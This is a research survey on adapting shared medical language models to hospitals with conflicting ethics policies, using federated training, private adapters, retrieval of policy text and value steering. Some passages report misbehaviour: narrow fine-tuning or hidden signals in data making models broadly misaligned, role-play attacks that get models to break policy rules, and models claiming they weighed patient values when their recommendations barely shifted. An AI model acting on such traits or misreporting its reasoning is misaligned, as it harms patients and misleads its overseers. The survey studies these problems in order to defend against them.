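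The theorem also assumes that the rule receives only rankings. It therefore doesn't cover the average, the minimum or the alpha rule, which use numerical rewards that show how strongly a hospital prefers one answer to another. But these rewards have to mean the same thing at every hospital. If B scores strictly and A scores generously, a 0.5 from B may express as much satisfaction as a 0.7 from A, and the server can't detect this from the scores alone.

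Numerical scores also give hospitals a reason to exaggerate. In the example, "proceed" has the highest average, though B scores it at 0. If B reported 1.0 instead of its true 0.5 for the compromise, "explain and refer", that answer's average would rise from 0.55 to 0.72 and become the highest. A and C could respond by reporting 0 for it. APPA gives more weight to hospitals that report lower scores. If two hospitals were equally satisfied but one reported every score 0.2 lower, that hospital would get about seven times the other's weight.

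Conitzer and colleagues note that the median, or middle score, resists this kind of exaggeration when evaluators only want the combined score to be close to their own. But the median rewards in the example are 0.9 for "proceed", 0.55 for "explain and refer" and 0.1 for "decline", so B still loses and cannot change that by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a deeply divided group might do better to split up and build more than one AI system. With completely separate models, hospitals would lose the medical knowledge they gain by training together, so it is more promising to separate only the parts of the model that hold their values.

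## Separate value parameters for each hospital

Hospitals could share the medical knowledge in a model and each keep a private adapter for its own values. When a patient asks about assisted dying, hospital A's copy of the model uses A's adapter and hospital B's copy uses B's, so the limit for a site-blind model no longer applies. This works only if training stores the values in the adapters and not in the shared part.

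### Training with private adapters

Jiang and Sarkar combine this design with DPO in a method called pFedDPO. They call the shared part the base. With hospitals as the participants, one round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current base to the participating hospitals.
2. Each hospital attaches the private adapter it saved from its previous round.
3. The hospital takes a few DPO steps on its own preference pairs. Each step changes both the base and the adapter.
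4. The hospital returns the change to the base and keeps the adapter.
5. The server averages the changed bases, counting every hospital equally no matter how many pairs it has.

Hospitals using pFedDPO return the whole base model, so they send more data than they would with adapters alone. Sharing only a low-rank update would reduce this, but Jiang and Sarkar leave that version to future work.

The adapters reduce conflict between the hospitals. Suppose, for example, that a single number determines how readily the model explains how to request an assisted death. A's preference pairs favour a value of +1, and B's favour −1. Without adapters, the hospitals push the base in opposite directions every round, and it fits neither. With them, the base can stay at 0 while A's adapter adds 1 and B's subtracts 1. Further training at either hospital then does not change the base.

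Jiang and Sarkar measure the conflict by comparing gradients. A gradient gives the direction and strength with which a hospital's data would change the base. If $g_h$ is the gradient of hospital $h$ and $\bar g$ is the average over all $N$ hospitals, the disagreement is

$$\kappa^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar g - g_h\|^2.$$

The quantity $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$ is the disagreement that remains once each adapter has absorbed as much as it can. If the loss in the example is half the squared distance from the favoured value, $\kappa^2$ is 1 and $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$ is 0.

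Their theorem limits how far the base can remain from a settled state, in which no small change would lower the average loss:

$$G \le \frac{2D}{\eta E R} + \frac{8L\eta\,\zeta^2}{S}\big(1 + 2L\eta E^2\big) + 16E(L\eta)^2\,\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2 + C\varepsilon.$$

Here $F$ is the hospitals' average loss if every adapter fitted the base perfectly. $G$ is the squared length of the gradient of $F$, averaged over the rounds, so a small $G$ means that the base has nearly settled. $D$ is the gap between $F$ at the start and the lowest value it can take. There are $R$ rounds with $E$ local steps of size $\eta$, $S$ hospitals take part in each round, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of $F$ can change. The terms on the right have different causes:

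- The term with $R$ below the line comes from the starting point and shrinks with more rounds.
- The term with $\zeta^2$ comes from the noise of training on small batches, and shrinks when more hospitals take part.
- The term with $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$ comes from disagreement that the adapters could not absorb.
- The last term, in which $C$ is a constant, comes from adapters that have not finished training.

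The bound for plain federated DPO has $\kappa^2$ in place of $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$ and lacks the last term. Private adapters therefore improve the bound if they lower it more by reducing disagreement than they raise it through incomplete training. Jiang and Sarkar show that $\kappa_{\text{eff}}^2$ is smaller than $\kappa^2$ only approximately, and only if the hospitals' adapters change the model along similar directions. No adapter, whatever its rank, can absorb disagreement from parts of the network it isn't attached to. The proof also assumes a simpler model than the transformers hospitals would use. Even where the proof holds, the bound concerns only how well the base has converged, which doesn't ensure that its policy is right for patients.

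### What the experiment measured

Jiang and Sarkar tested pFedDPO on DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, using five simulated clients with 120 preference pairs each. None of the data were medical. One dataset pairs Reddit comments on the same post and treats the one with more votes as preferred. The other, from Anthropic, contains chatbot conversations in which paid workers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. The table gives approximate results after 80 rounds.

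| Method | Gradient norm, Reddit | Accuracy, Reddit | Accuracy, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pooled data | 0.70 | 75% | 80% |
| Federated DPO | 0.2 | 82% | 92% |
| pFedDPO | 0.02 | 80% | 95% |

The gradient norm measures how far training is from settling, and pFedDPO lowered it as the theory predicts. The gain in accuracy is much less clear. On Reddit, federated DPO without private parameters did slightly better than pFedDPO. On Anthropic's data, pFedDPO's reported 95% accuracy conflicts with the results for individual clients, which average 90% to 92% and would leave no advantage. Pooled training probably did worst because it used batches of 4 pairs, while the five clients together processed 20 pairs at each step.

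These accuracies were measured on the same pairs the clients trained on, so they show that each client's copy can fit its own examples, but not that it would handle new ones correctly. Each client went through its 120 pairs about eight times, and its adapter alone had 147,456 adjustable numbers, more than 1,200 per pair. A model with that many adjustable numbers per pair can memorise its examples without learning the preference behind them.

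The adapters also had no systematically different standards to learn, because Jiang and Sarkar divided the pairs among the clients at random. Accuracy on Reddit ranged from about 75% to 85% across clients. Jiang and Sarkar attribute this spread to differing preferences, but with 120 pairs per client, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly that size. Accuracy also measures only which of two given answers the model favours. To estimate a compliance rate, a hospital would need the model's own answers to new questions.

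### One shared model or several

Another way to avoid averaging opposite preferences is to group similar hospitals and train one model per group. For example, hospitals that provide assisted dying could share one model, and those that forbid it could share another. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a single shared model that each participant then fine-tunes on its own data.

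The reward models started from a language model with 500 million parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 52,000 prompts, and the two differed either in reading level (elementary or PhD) or in humour. Forty simulated clients each had one preference about reading level and one about humour, which made four groups. Some clients therefore marked as better the kind of answer that others marked as worse, as hospitals A and B would. Each client set aside 50 pairs for testing, so these accuracies, unlike those for pFedDPO, were measured on examples not used in training.

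| Starting model | Equal groups, before local training | Equal groups, after 10 steps | Unequal groups, before local training | Unequal groups, after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled data | 50.5% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| One model per group, groups known | 92.2% | 91.5% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| One federated model | 50.4% | 93.5% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| One federated model, groups sampled equally | – | – | 55.0% | 92.4% |

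With equal groups, the single federated model initially performed no better than chance, but after ten steps of local training it beat the models built for each group. According to Kim and colleagues, every client's data taught the model to recognise reading level and humour, so averaging strengthened that skill, while the clients' opposite preferences largely cancelled out. Local training then only had to learn which direction each client preferred. Hospitals might similarly train a shared model to recognise when an answer contains a referral, while each decides for itself whether the referral makes the answer better or worse.

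When the groups were unequal, with 30 clients preferring elementary answers and 10 preferring PhD-level ones, the preferences no longer cancelled out. The shared model favoured the majority's preference so strongly that ten local steps changed almost nothing. Drawing clients equally from each group solved this. Doubling the federated training to 400 rounds also helped, raising accuracy after ten local steps to 90.6%.

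A server wouldn't normally know the groups, so Kim and colleagues developed a way to find them. The server trains several trial models, and each client repeatedly joins the one that best predicts its preferences. The server then discards the trial models and trains a single shared model, drawing equally on the groups it has found. In the synthetic data, the method recovered all four groups exactly.

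*Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models*, an earlier dissertation by the same first author, concluded that one shared model is enough even with unequal groups. But its groups of 5, 15, 15 and 5 clients put 20 clients on each side of both preferences, so neither preference had a minority side. That probably explains why it did not find the problem that appeared in the later study, where the split was 30 to 10. A hospital federation would be split more like the later study, or even less evenly, since Catholic hospitals, for example, are a small minority in the United States.

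The dissertation also shows that clustering can go wrong when the number of clusters doesn't match the number of groups. With three clusters for four groups, some clients shared a model with clients who had opposite preferences. With five, one group was split, which left less data for each of its models. Hospitals don't fall into a natural number of clusters, because two that agree about assisted dying may disagree about referral or ventilators. Equal sampling has the same problem, since a grouping that balances opinion on one issue can leave it unbalanced on another.

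Kim and colleagues also tested the methods on comparisons of Reddit post summaries made by 34 real people. After 240 local steps, accuracy was 54.6% for models trained by each person alone, 57.1% with clustering, 63.0% with one shared model and 64.4% with their group-balanced version of the shared model. The 1.4-point difference between the two shared models could be due to chance, but both clearly beat clustering.

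The evidence so far favours one shared model with local fine-tuning, provided that the majority doesn't dominate the shared part. But this evidence comes from much simpler preferences than a hospital's. In the synthetic test, each client had about 1,200 training pairs to express two preferences. A hospital standard contains many rules, some of which rarely come up, and a model that has learned the hospital's position on tube feeding still has to learn its position on referral.

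### A learned code for each hospital

A third approach gives each participant a short code instead of its own adapter. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents a participant's preferences as a list of 32 numbers, called a latent variable because nobody observes it directly. An encoder infers the numbers from the differences between answers the participant preferred and answers it rejected. The shared model takes the code as an extra input, so its answers can vary by participant.

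Training encourages each client's code to help predict that client's choices while staying close to a default distribution, called the prior. A client with few examples gains little from an accurate code but still incurs the full penalty for departing from the prior. Every client's code can then revert to the prior and carry no information, a failure known as posterior collapse. Koo and colleagues counter this by building each client's prior from other clients' codes, with weights that the client learns, and by pulling the codes towards clearly separated reference points.

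They tested the method on Anthropic's data. Half the clients had only pairs about helpfulness, and the other half had only pairs about harmlessness. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model. For Gemma-2B with 10 clients, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers 73% of the time for helpfulness and 96% for harmlessness, compared with 52% and 83% for federated DPO. With 100 clients, each with less data, the figures fell to 60% and 92%, still well above those for federated DPO.

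Clients that had taken no part in training scored 63% and 91%, almost as high as the 65% and 94% for those that had. This could help a hospital that joins late, since the model can infer its code from its examples without further training. But the test had only two kinds of client and two reference points. A hospital that forbids assisted dying but lets each clinician decide about referral might end up with the code of a stricter or looser hospital, and its staff could not tell by reading the 32 numbers.

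The published formula for the reward model adds an adjustment that depends on the code but not on the two answers. On its own, this adjustment would favour either the first or the second answer regardless of content. The reported gains may therefore depend on other parts of the system.

### From written policy to training examples

All of these methods need preference data, which are pairs of answers ranked by the hospital's standard, and a written policy doesn't contain such pairs. Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, converted legal and ethical texts into training examples. Their benchmark, MedES, draws on 260 Chinese laws, professional standards and ethical guidelines, from which they extracted 1,278 rules covering 12 areas, including organ transplantation, end-of-life care and the allocation of public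 health resources.

One rule requires sperm donors, recipients and children to remain anonymous to each other. A language model used rules like this to write questions in the style of real users. In one, a donor says a doctor invited him to supply photos and details of his family to help couples choose. Before training, a seven-billion-parameter model responded with general advice about privacy and data security. After training, it identified the conflict with the confidentiality rule and suggested asking the hospital's ethics committee to investigate.

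To produce the training answers, a model with 671 billion parameters wrote several responses to each question. An automated evaluator then checked six things:

- whether the response broke a law or ethical rule or contained factual errors
- whether it encouraged unsafe or illegal behaviour
- whether it recognised the ethical problem
- whether it cited a relevant rule
- whether it gave practical advice
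- whether it showed empathy

Jin and colleagues trained the small model only on responses that passed every check. After each of five rounds, they tested it and generated more questions in the areas where it did badly. They had trained the evaluator on the judgements of six undergraduates, aged 18 to 20, with training in medicine and ethics. It matched human judgements at least 97% of the time on each check.

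The results depend greatly on the type of question:

| Model | Risky answers to open questions | Overall score, open questions | Accuracy on questions about rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, untrained | 16.2% | 0.23 | 26.8% |
| 7B model after five rounds | 3.2% | 0.94 | 43.1% |
| 7B model with retrieval | – | – | 58.6% |
| 671B model | 3.4% | 0.81 | 60.2% |

On open questions, the small model scored higher than the large one that had written its training answers. Part of this gain came from training for the test, since the evaluator selected the training answers by the same six criteria used for scoring, and benchmark results determined which areas got more data. On factual questions about the rules, the trained model answered only 43% correctly. It had learned the rules much less well than it had learned to write answers that cite them. An otherwise similar model that was given relevant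 texts to look up answered 59% correctly.

A hospital could run the same process on its own policies. Jin and colleagues suggest adapting it to other legal and cultural settings by replacing the source documents. Responses that fail the evaluator's checks could serve as the rejected answers for DPO. Hospitals A and B could use the same questions about assisted dying, with separate evaluators that mark opposite answers as better.

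However, a policy rarely settles every detail of an answer, and the large model that writes the responses fills the gaps. If B's policy forbids assisted dying but doesn't cover how to respond to a distressed patient, B's adapter will learn the large model's approach. Someone at the hospital would have to read the examples to notice this. The requirement to cite a rule could also mislead patients, who may trust an answer more when it names a policy, even if it gets the policy wrong.

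### Values in the shared part

Private adapters let each hospital store its values separately, but pFedDPO doesn't force the values into the adapters. In the earlier example, a base of 0 with adapters of +1 and −1 satisfied both hospitals. A base of 0.8 with adapters of +0.2 and −1.8 fits their preferences just as well. The loss depends only on the sum of base and adapter, so it is the same whether the base is neutral or leans towards A.

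How training begins affects which of these it reaches. An adapter starts at zero and learns nothing at first, so the early rounds train the hospitals' preferences into the base. If nine hospitals favour +1 and one favours −1, these rounds move the base towards the average, 0.8. Every hospital could later comply by adjusting its adapter. But carry-over would still occur if a new hospital used the base before training an adapter, or if an existing hospital's adapter failed to load, because patients there would get the majority's policy.

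The simplest check is to remove the adapters and put the conflict cases to the base alone. If values and knowledge had separated, its answers would lean no further towards any hospital than the starting model's did. Jiang and Sarkar did not run this test, but Kim and colleagues in effect did for their shared reward model, by measuring it before local training. With unequal groups, it agreed with about 98% of the preferences in one majority group and only about 10% in one minority group. Even with equal groups, agreement ranged from about 20% to 80%. The shared part had absorbed a good deal of some groups' values. (It had no private adapters during joint training, which might have absorbed some of them.)

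To keep preference pairs out of the base, hospitals could train it only on medical tasks, freeze it, and then train the adapters. This seems safer than pFedDPO's joint training, and it would also prevent one hospital's later preference training from affecting the others. However, the base would no longer learn shared skills, such as recognising a referral, from the preference data.

Freezing the base model doesn't remove values it learned from clinical notes, which record local practice. Even what looks like medical knowledge can depend on a hospital's choices. Suppose a hospital withdraws life support early from patients with a certain brain injury. Nearly all of them die, though some might have recovered if the hospital had waited. A shared model trained on the notes would learn that the injury is nearly always fatal. It would then present the result of one hospital's threshold for withdrawing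 life support as a fact about the injury, and training another hospital's adapter would be unlikely to correct it.

A model might also pick up values from data that do not mention them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned (inclined to harmful or deceptive behaviour) when trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model, even after the researchers remove numbers with negative associations, such as 666. No one has tested whether a hospital's ethical standard can spread this way. Still, hospitals that exchange examples written by their locally trained models should not assume that deleting every mention of assisted dying makes the examples neutral.

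### Side effects of narrow training

An adapter trained on a few ethical rules can change behaviour that the rules do not cover. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues also describe experiments by others in which training on narrow sets of harmful advice, including bad medical advice, produced rates of up to 40%.

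None of these experiments used a hospital policy, and a hospital's decision not to offer assisted dying is very different from bad medical advice. In a control experiment where the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, the same code did not cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content. If that also holds for hospital policies, examples that openly say "this hospital does not provide assisted dying, but staff can help you transfer" would be safer than examples that silently leave the option out, because the omissions could teach a model to withhold information from patients generally.

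Researchers disagree about how common this effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the intended task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. In their medical tests, early stopping kept untruthful answers from spreading in 67% of cases. Betley and colleagues are less optimistic about early stopping because their models kept improving at the narrow task after the misalignment had begun to grow.

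According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect occurs even with a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, and its cause remains contested. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) warns that optimising an adapter for local goals can override the safe behaviour of a frozen base model. After training an adapter on its policy about assisted dying, a hospital should therefore retest the model on drug doses, suicide risk and other questions the policy does not address.

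### Small hospitals and changed standards

Small hospitals have the most to gain from a shared model, but they also have little data for adapting it to their own standards. In Kim and colleagues' synthetic test with equal groups, clients that trained alone reached only 58% accuracy after 80 steps, compared with 95% for those that started from the shared model. The advantage was smaller with Gemma-2B, a stronger starting model, which reached 67.7% alone and 71.5% from the shared start on the real annotators' data. Current models are far more capable than either, so they may need fewer local examples, but these studies cannot show how few.

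Written policies can make up for some of the shortage. The number of examples a hospital can generate from a policy doesn't depend on how many patients it treats, so a small hospital with clear rules could produce as many as a large one. The bottleneck is checking the examples. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 160 physicians spent two months reviewing examples for a Chinese medical model and kept 311,088 of them. At least two clinicians approved each one, which comes to about 3,900 approvals per physician. At that pace, one physician would need about two months to give 2,000 examples two approvals each. Those examples covered medicine in general, and contested ethical cases would probably take longer.

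A hospital has to repeat some of this work whenever its standards change. For example, after the bishops revised the Catholic directives in November 2025, a Catholic hospital with such an adapter would have had to find every training pair that reflected the old text. Adding a few new pairs would not have been enough, because the old ones would have outweighed them, as A's pairs outweighed B's in pooled training.

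Retraining the adapter takes little compute, but it can make the model worse at following rules that have not changed. In the last two rounds of training on MedES, the model became slightly worse in some areas where it had done well, which Jin and colleagues attribute to a lack of new data for those areas. The hospital would therefore have to include examples of its unchanged rules in the new training data and repeat all its tests.

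With pFedDPO, a new adapter might not completely remove the old standard, because earlier rounds also trained the base on the old preferences, and every participating hospital received the result. To be certain of removing these traces, the federation would have to retrain the base without the old preference pairs, which would burden all its members. If the hospital instead supplied its rules in the prompt, it could change a standard by editing the text.

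## Giving the model a hospital's rules at the time of use

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers, and it can contain instructions as well as the patient's question. If every hospital runs the same parameters but adds its own policy to the prompt, the model can give each hospital the answer its policy requires without any local training. The limit on site-blind models no longer applies, because the probability of answer $y$ becomes $\pi(y \mid x, p_h)$, where $p_h$ is the policy text of hospital $h$, and this text differs between A and B. In practice, this requires a system that finds the right policy text and a model that follows it.

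### From question to answer

Suppose the two hospitals have these short policies on assisted dying, both invented for this example:

- Hospital A: "Patients who meet the legal criteria may have an assisted death here. Tell patients who ask how to request an assessment."
- Hospital B: "We do not provide assisted dying or refer patients for it. Tell patients this, and offer palliative care. If a patient has already chosen another provider and asks for a transfer, help to arrange it."

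When an inpatient asks "What are my options here?", the system could work as follows:

1. It identifies the hospital from the bedside device or the staff account. It ignores claims made in the conversation, since otherwise anyone at B could get A's policy by claiming to be at A.
2. It searches that hospital's documents for the relevant rules.
3. It adds the rules to the model's instructions, with their dates.
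4. The model writes an answer.
5. A second model compares the answer with the rules. The system then shows the answer, asks for a new one or passes the question to staff.

This design is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, and the search in step 2 is the "retrieval". *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes a typical version for parking instructions, visitor policies and similar documents. The system splits the documents into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (pieces of words) and represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers. It then gives the model the five passages closest in meaning to the question. Labels on the documents can restrict the search, for example to one hospital. If a label is wrong, the model could receive another hospital's policy word for word, so it would be safer for each hospital to keep its own collection.

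The patient's question, "What are my options here?", is hard to search with because it doesn't mention assisted dying. *PriHA* (2026), an assistant for primary care in Hong Kong, combines keyword search with search by meaning to deal with a similar problem. Keyword search finds "Elderly Health Care Voucher" when a user types that term, but not when the user asks about "medical discounts for seniors". Searching by meaning helps with paraphrases, but the passages closest in meaning to the patient's question might be about meals. A passage can also end too early. If the model were given only the first two sentences of B's policy, it would be missing the instruction that staff should help with some transfers.

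A hospital could include all its rules on contested subjects in every prompt instead of searching for the relevant ones. Its rules on assisted dying, reproductive care and resuscitation might fill a few pages, which current models can easily read. The model would then have to work out which rules apply.

### Responses to stated values

Some hospital standards are priorities, such as giving great weight to patients' wishes, rather than specific rules. The closest clinical evidence on whether models act on such priorities concerns preferences stated by patients. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two cases based on notes about patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and substance use disorder.

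Each case came with either no stated preference or one of 12 preference statements, which expressed opposite positions on six subjects: autonomy, quality versus length of life, risk, treatment burden, cost, and natural versus conventional treatment. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5. For eight of the statements, Basu had predicted whether the rating should rise or fall.

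| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift, in points | Shifts in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.71 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.52 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 8 of 8 |

All four models reported taking the patient's values into account every time they received any. Basu concludes that these reports can hide how little the recommendations change. Gemini 3 Pro does show a gap between what it reported and what it recommended, since its recommendations failed to shift in the predicted direction three times. The sizes of the shifts are harder to interpret, because Basu compares them with a maximum of 4 points. Only a model that starts at one end of the scale could shift that far, and one that starts at 2 can fall by only 1 point.

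Four of the eight predictions were rises and four were falls. A model that always moved as far as possible in the predicted direction would therefore average 2 points on those eight statements, wherever it started. If it did not move on the other four, its average over all 12 would be 1.33, and DeepSeek-R1's 1.10 is not far below that. A patient's mention of cost also should not always move a doctor to the extreme.

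The differences between the models' starting points matter more for a hospital. GPT-5.2 started 1.5 points above Claude and Gemini, a larger gap than any model's average shift. In these two cases, the choice of model affected the recommendation more than a typical patient statement did.

Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond more to the patient's values, using only the chest-discomfort case:

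- scoring each treatment against several criteria
- reporting its default leanings before and after reading the preference
- explaining what it would recommend to a patient with the opposite values
- following worked examples
- listing the patient's values before answering
- having a second model review the recommendation

Scoring treatments and reporting leanings each raised the number of predicted shifts from four to five out of eight. The contrast and the worked examples increased the average shift but did not improve its direction, while listing the values slightly reduced it. The review had no effect because the system recorded the second model's criticism but didn't use it to revise the recommendation. None of the differences was statistically significant. With one case and one run per statement, the experiment can't show whether better prompts would help.

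Prompts have a clearer effect when studies measure the values a model expresses. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) found that naming a value in the prompt raised a score for agreement with that value from 0.57 to 0.83 in general conversation. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) assigned ten models perspectives for or against each of ten values. In 93 of the 100 model-value pairs, the model expressed the value most strongly with the supporting perspective, less with none and least with the opposing one. Neither result shows that a prompt would change a model's clinical decisions.

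### Steering with roles and activations

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of steerability, built from existing surveys and moral scenarios about health. Most of its 15,340 steerability items present a situation, such as refusing a vaccine, and a value, right or duty. The model has to judge whether the value supports the situation, opposes it or could do either, so random guessing would score about 33%. This tests whether a model understands what a value implies, which is necessary for following a standard but is closer to describing a position than to using it to make decisions.

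Shetty and colleagues tried adding a general reminder to reflect the specified value. Later methods are more elaborate. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), one model invents several characters for each situation and gives each one a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a position such as patient or public health official. A model then writes a comment from each character's point of view, and the main model bases its answer on the most relevant comment.

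Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They compare the activations for pairs of texts that differ only in their stance on a value, which gives a direction $v$ for that value. While the model writes, they add a multiple of this direction to its activations $h$:

$$\hat{h} = h + \lambda v.$$

A small classifier sets the strength $\lambda$ for each input so the change is no larger than necessary. The method chooses six relevant values from a list of 31, writes a steered comment for each, and gives the main model the comment that best fits the requested value.

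The table gives accuracy on the items that pair a situation with a value. Llama 3 8B wrote the comments used for the activation results.

| Main model | Value stated in the question | With a reminder | With roles | With changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.3% | 34.2% | 38.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.5% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7% | 68.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |
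| Qwen 2.5 14B | 72.1% | 72.0% | 48.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.6% | 69.8% | 48.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.5% | – | 51.4% | 63.1% |

Changing activations helped the weakest models most. For three of the four models that already scored above 60%, stating the value in the question worked better, perhaps because a comment from a small steered model distracted a more capable one. All of these models are far behind current ones, which probably need help from steering even less.

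The figures for roles come from Zheng and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues report much higher figures for their own method, between 58% and 67% for most models. For Qwen 2.5 14B, they report 66.5% across the whole steerability test. Zheng and colleagues report 48.3% on the value items and 47.5% on the opinion questions that make up the rest of the test, and any weighted average of those two scores is well below 66.5%. The two papers share three authors, but the later one does not explain the difference, so the case for roles is weak.

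Broad values also leave out much of what a hospital needs. The 31 values include "tradition" and "benevolence", but neither determines whether B's staff may arrange a transfer. B could create a direction for its own rule from pairs of contrasting examples, but it would have to write those pairs, which would be much like the training data for an adapter.

### Following written rules

Models follow specific rules much better than general values, at least when a request is simple. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 300 generated policies for organisations in 30 industries, using requests for things the policies prohibited. GPT-4o's answers clearly or nearly violated the policy for 37.6% of requests when the policy was not in the prompt, and for 1.2% when it was. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, adding the policy reduced the rate from 45.8%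 to 12.4%.

Results were different for persistent users, played by another model that planned up to five strategies for breaking each rule and held conversations of up to seven turns. GPT-4o broke 25% of the rules under at least one strategy, and Qwen3 8B broke 84%. Successful strategies often involved asking the model to play a role. These models are old, and few patients would plan an attack. But a frightened patient at hospital B might ask the same thing in several ways, or ask what a doctor at another hospital would suggest.

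Liu and colleagues tested nine models that were current in spring 2026. When only one rule mattered, the five models compared made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of cases. When one answer had to satisfy several rules, error rates across all nine ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 27.0%. Longer requests were not noticeably harder than shorter ones, so the difficulty seems to come from combining the rules. Of 1,000 human-labelled real conversations with deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one policy.

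Seven of the nine models did worst on rules with a precondition, which require the model to check something before it helps. B's transfer rule has one, since staff may help only after the patient has chosen another provider. When a request encouraged helping before checking, models failed 55.2% of the time. A model at B could make this mistake by offering, in one sentence, to find a provider and arrange the transfer.

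Models may also follow a hospital's rules less reliably when those rules forbid an act than when they allow it. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,920 requests in eight simulated organisations. The models handled over 95% of legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13% to 40% of forbidden requests designed to get around the rules.

Checking answers before patients see them would catch some of these errors. *AdaGuard* (2026) has a checking model consider each policy separately, which keeps the task simple, but the right answer at B depends on how several rules fit together. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of checking 200 answers that people had labelled. A checker that received all the organisation's policies agreed with 56.5% of the human labels. One that received a list of what each answer should include and avoid agreed with 80.5%, but it still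 missed 30% of the errors and flagged about 5% of the correct answers.

If those rates hold for GPT-5.5, its true error rate on requests with several rules was about 17%, and the checker missed errors in about 5% of all its answers. Even if the system corrected every error the checker caught, the missed errors would use up the 5% allowed by a hospital that requires 95% compliance. Newer models should do better, but a hospital can't write a list in advance for every question. It could write lists for common conflict cases, where errors matter most.

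### Policies that do not settle the answer

A patient at B might ask for the number of a public information line about assisted dying. B's policy forbids referrals but doesn't define them, so it is unclear whether giving the number counts as one. Unless the model's instructions cover such gaps, its training will determine the response, and the patient will have no way to tell that the response isn't B's policy.

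*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), from a Japanese university hospital, includes instructions for this problem. The model must check a document's edition, date and scope, and must not claim that the documents contain something it couldn't confirm. If it has no documents, it must not guess hospital-specific values. At B, the assistant could explain that the written policy doesn't cover the information line and offer to call the ethics service. It should also record the question so that someone can fill the gap. The same response would suit a technical failure that stops any policy from loading, since the model would otherwise be site-blind again.

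Outdated policies are harder to detect. Suppose A's policy describes a 15-day waiting period and the law has since shortened it to seven. A model that follows the policy exactly will mislead patients, and its high compliance will hide the error. This problem is realistic because many of the policies that Washington hospitals had posted online were expired or overdue for review. The system can warn staff about any document past its review date, but it can't detect the change in the law unless someone adds the new law to the collection.

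If a hospital's policies contradict each other, the model's answer can depend on how a patient words the question. Suppose B also has a general policy that staff must name other providers for any service B does not offer. The system might retrieve the ban on referrals for a question about "assisted dying", but the general duty for one about "services you don't have". Each answer would accurately cite a current policy. If the system retrieved both policies, the model would have to choose which one to follow.

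Hospitals can reduce this problem by specifying which rules take precedence. *PriHA* treats policy documents certified by the Hong Kong government as more reliable than other administrative web pages. B could similarly decide that law comes before hospital policy and that a specific policy comes before a general one, so the ban on referrals would prevail. But B might have meant a newer general policy to replace the older ban, so ordering policies by date could give the opposite result. Someone at B has to decide which order to use, and until then the model should pass the question to staff.

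### Rules that conflict with trained values

A hospital's rule sometimes conflicts with a tendency the model learned in training. A model trained to avoid discussing ways to end a life might refuse to explain assessments at hospital A, even though A's policy requires it. A model trained to be helpful might name a willing physician when used at hospital B, against B's policy. Varshney and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness leads models to accommodate users even when doing so violates a policy, and Choi and colleagues' results fit that explanation.

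How far a hospital's policy text must shift the model's odds depends on where those odds start. In the earlier example, pooled training multiplied the odds of A's answer by 81. If the odds had been even before that training, B's policy text would have to shift them by a factor of 81 × 99, or about 8,000, for the model to give B's answer 99% of the time. Without the pooled training, a factor of 99 would be enough. Hospitals that plan to supply their rules as text should therefore not train the shared model on conflicting preferences unless the training examples include those rules.

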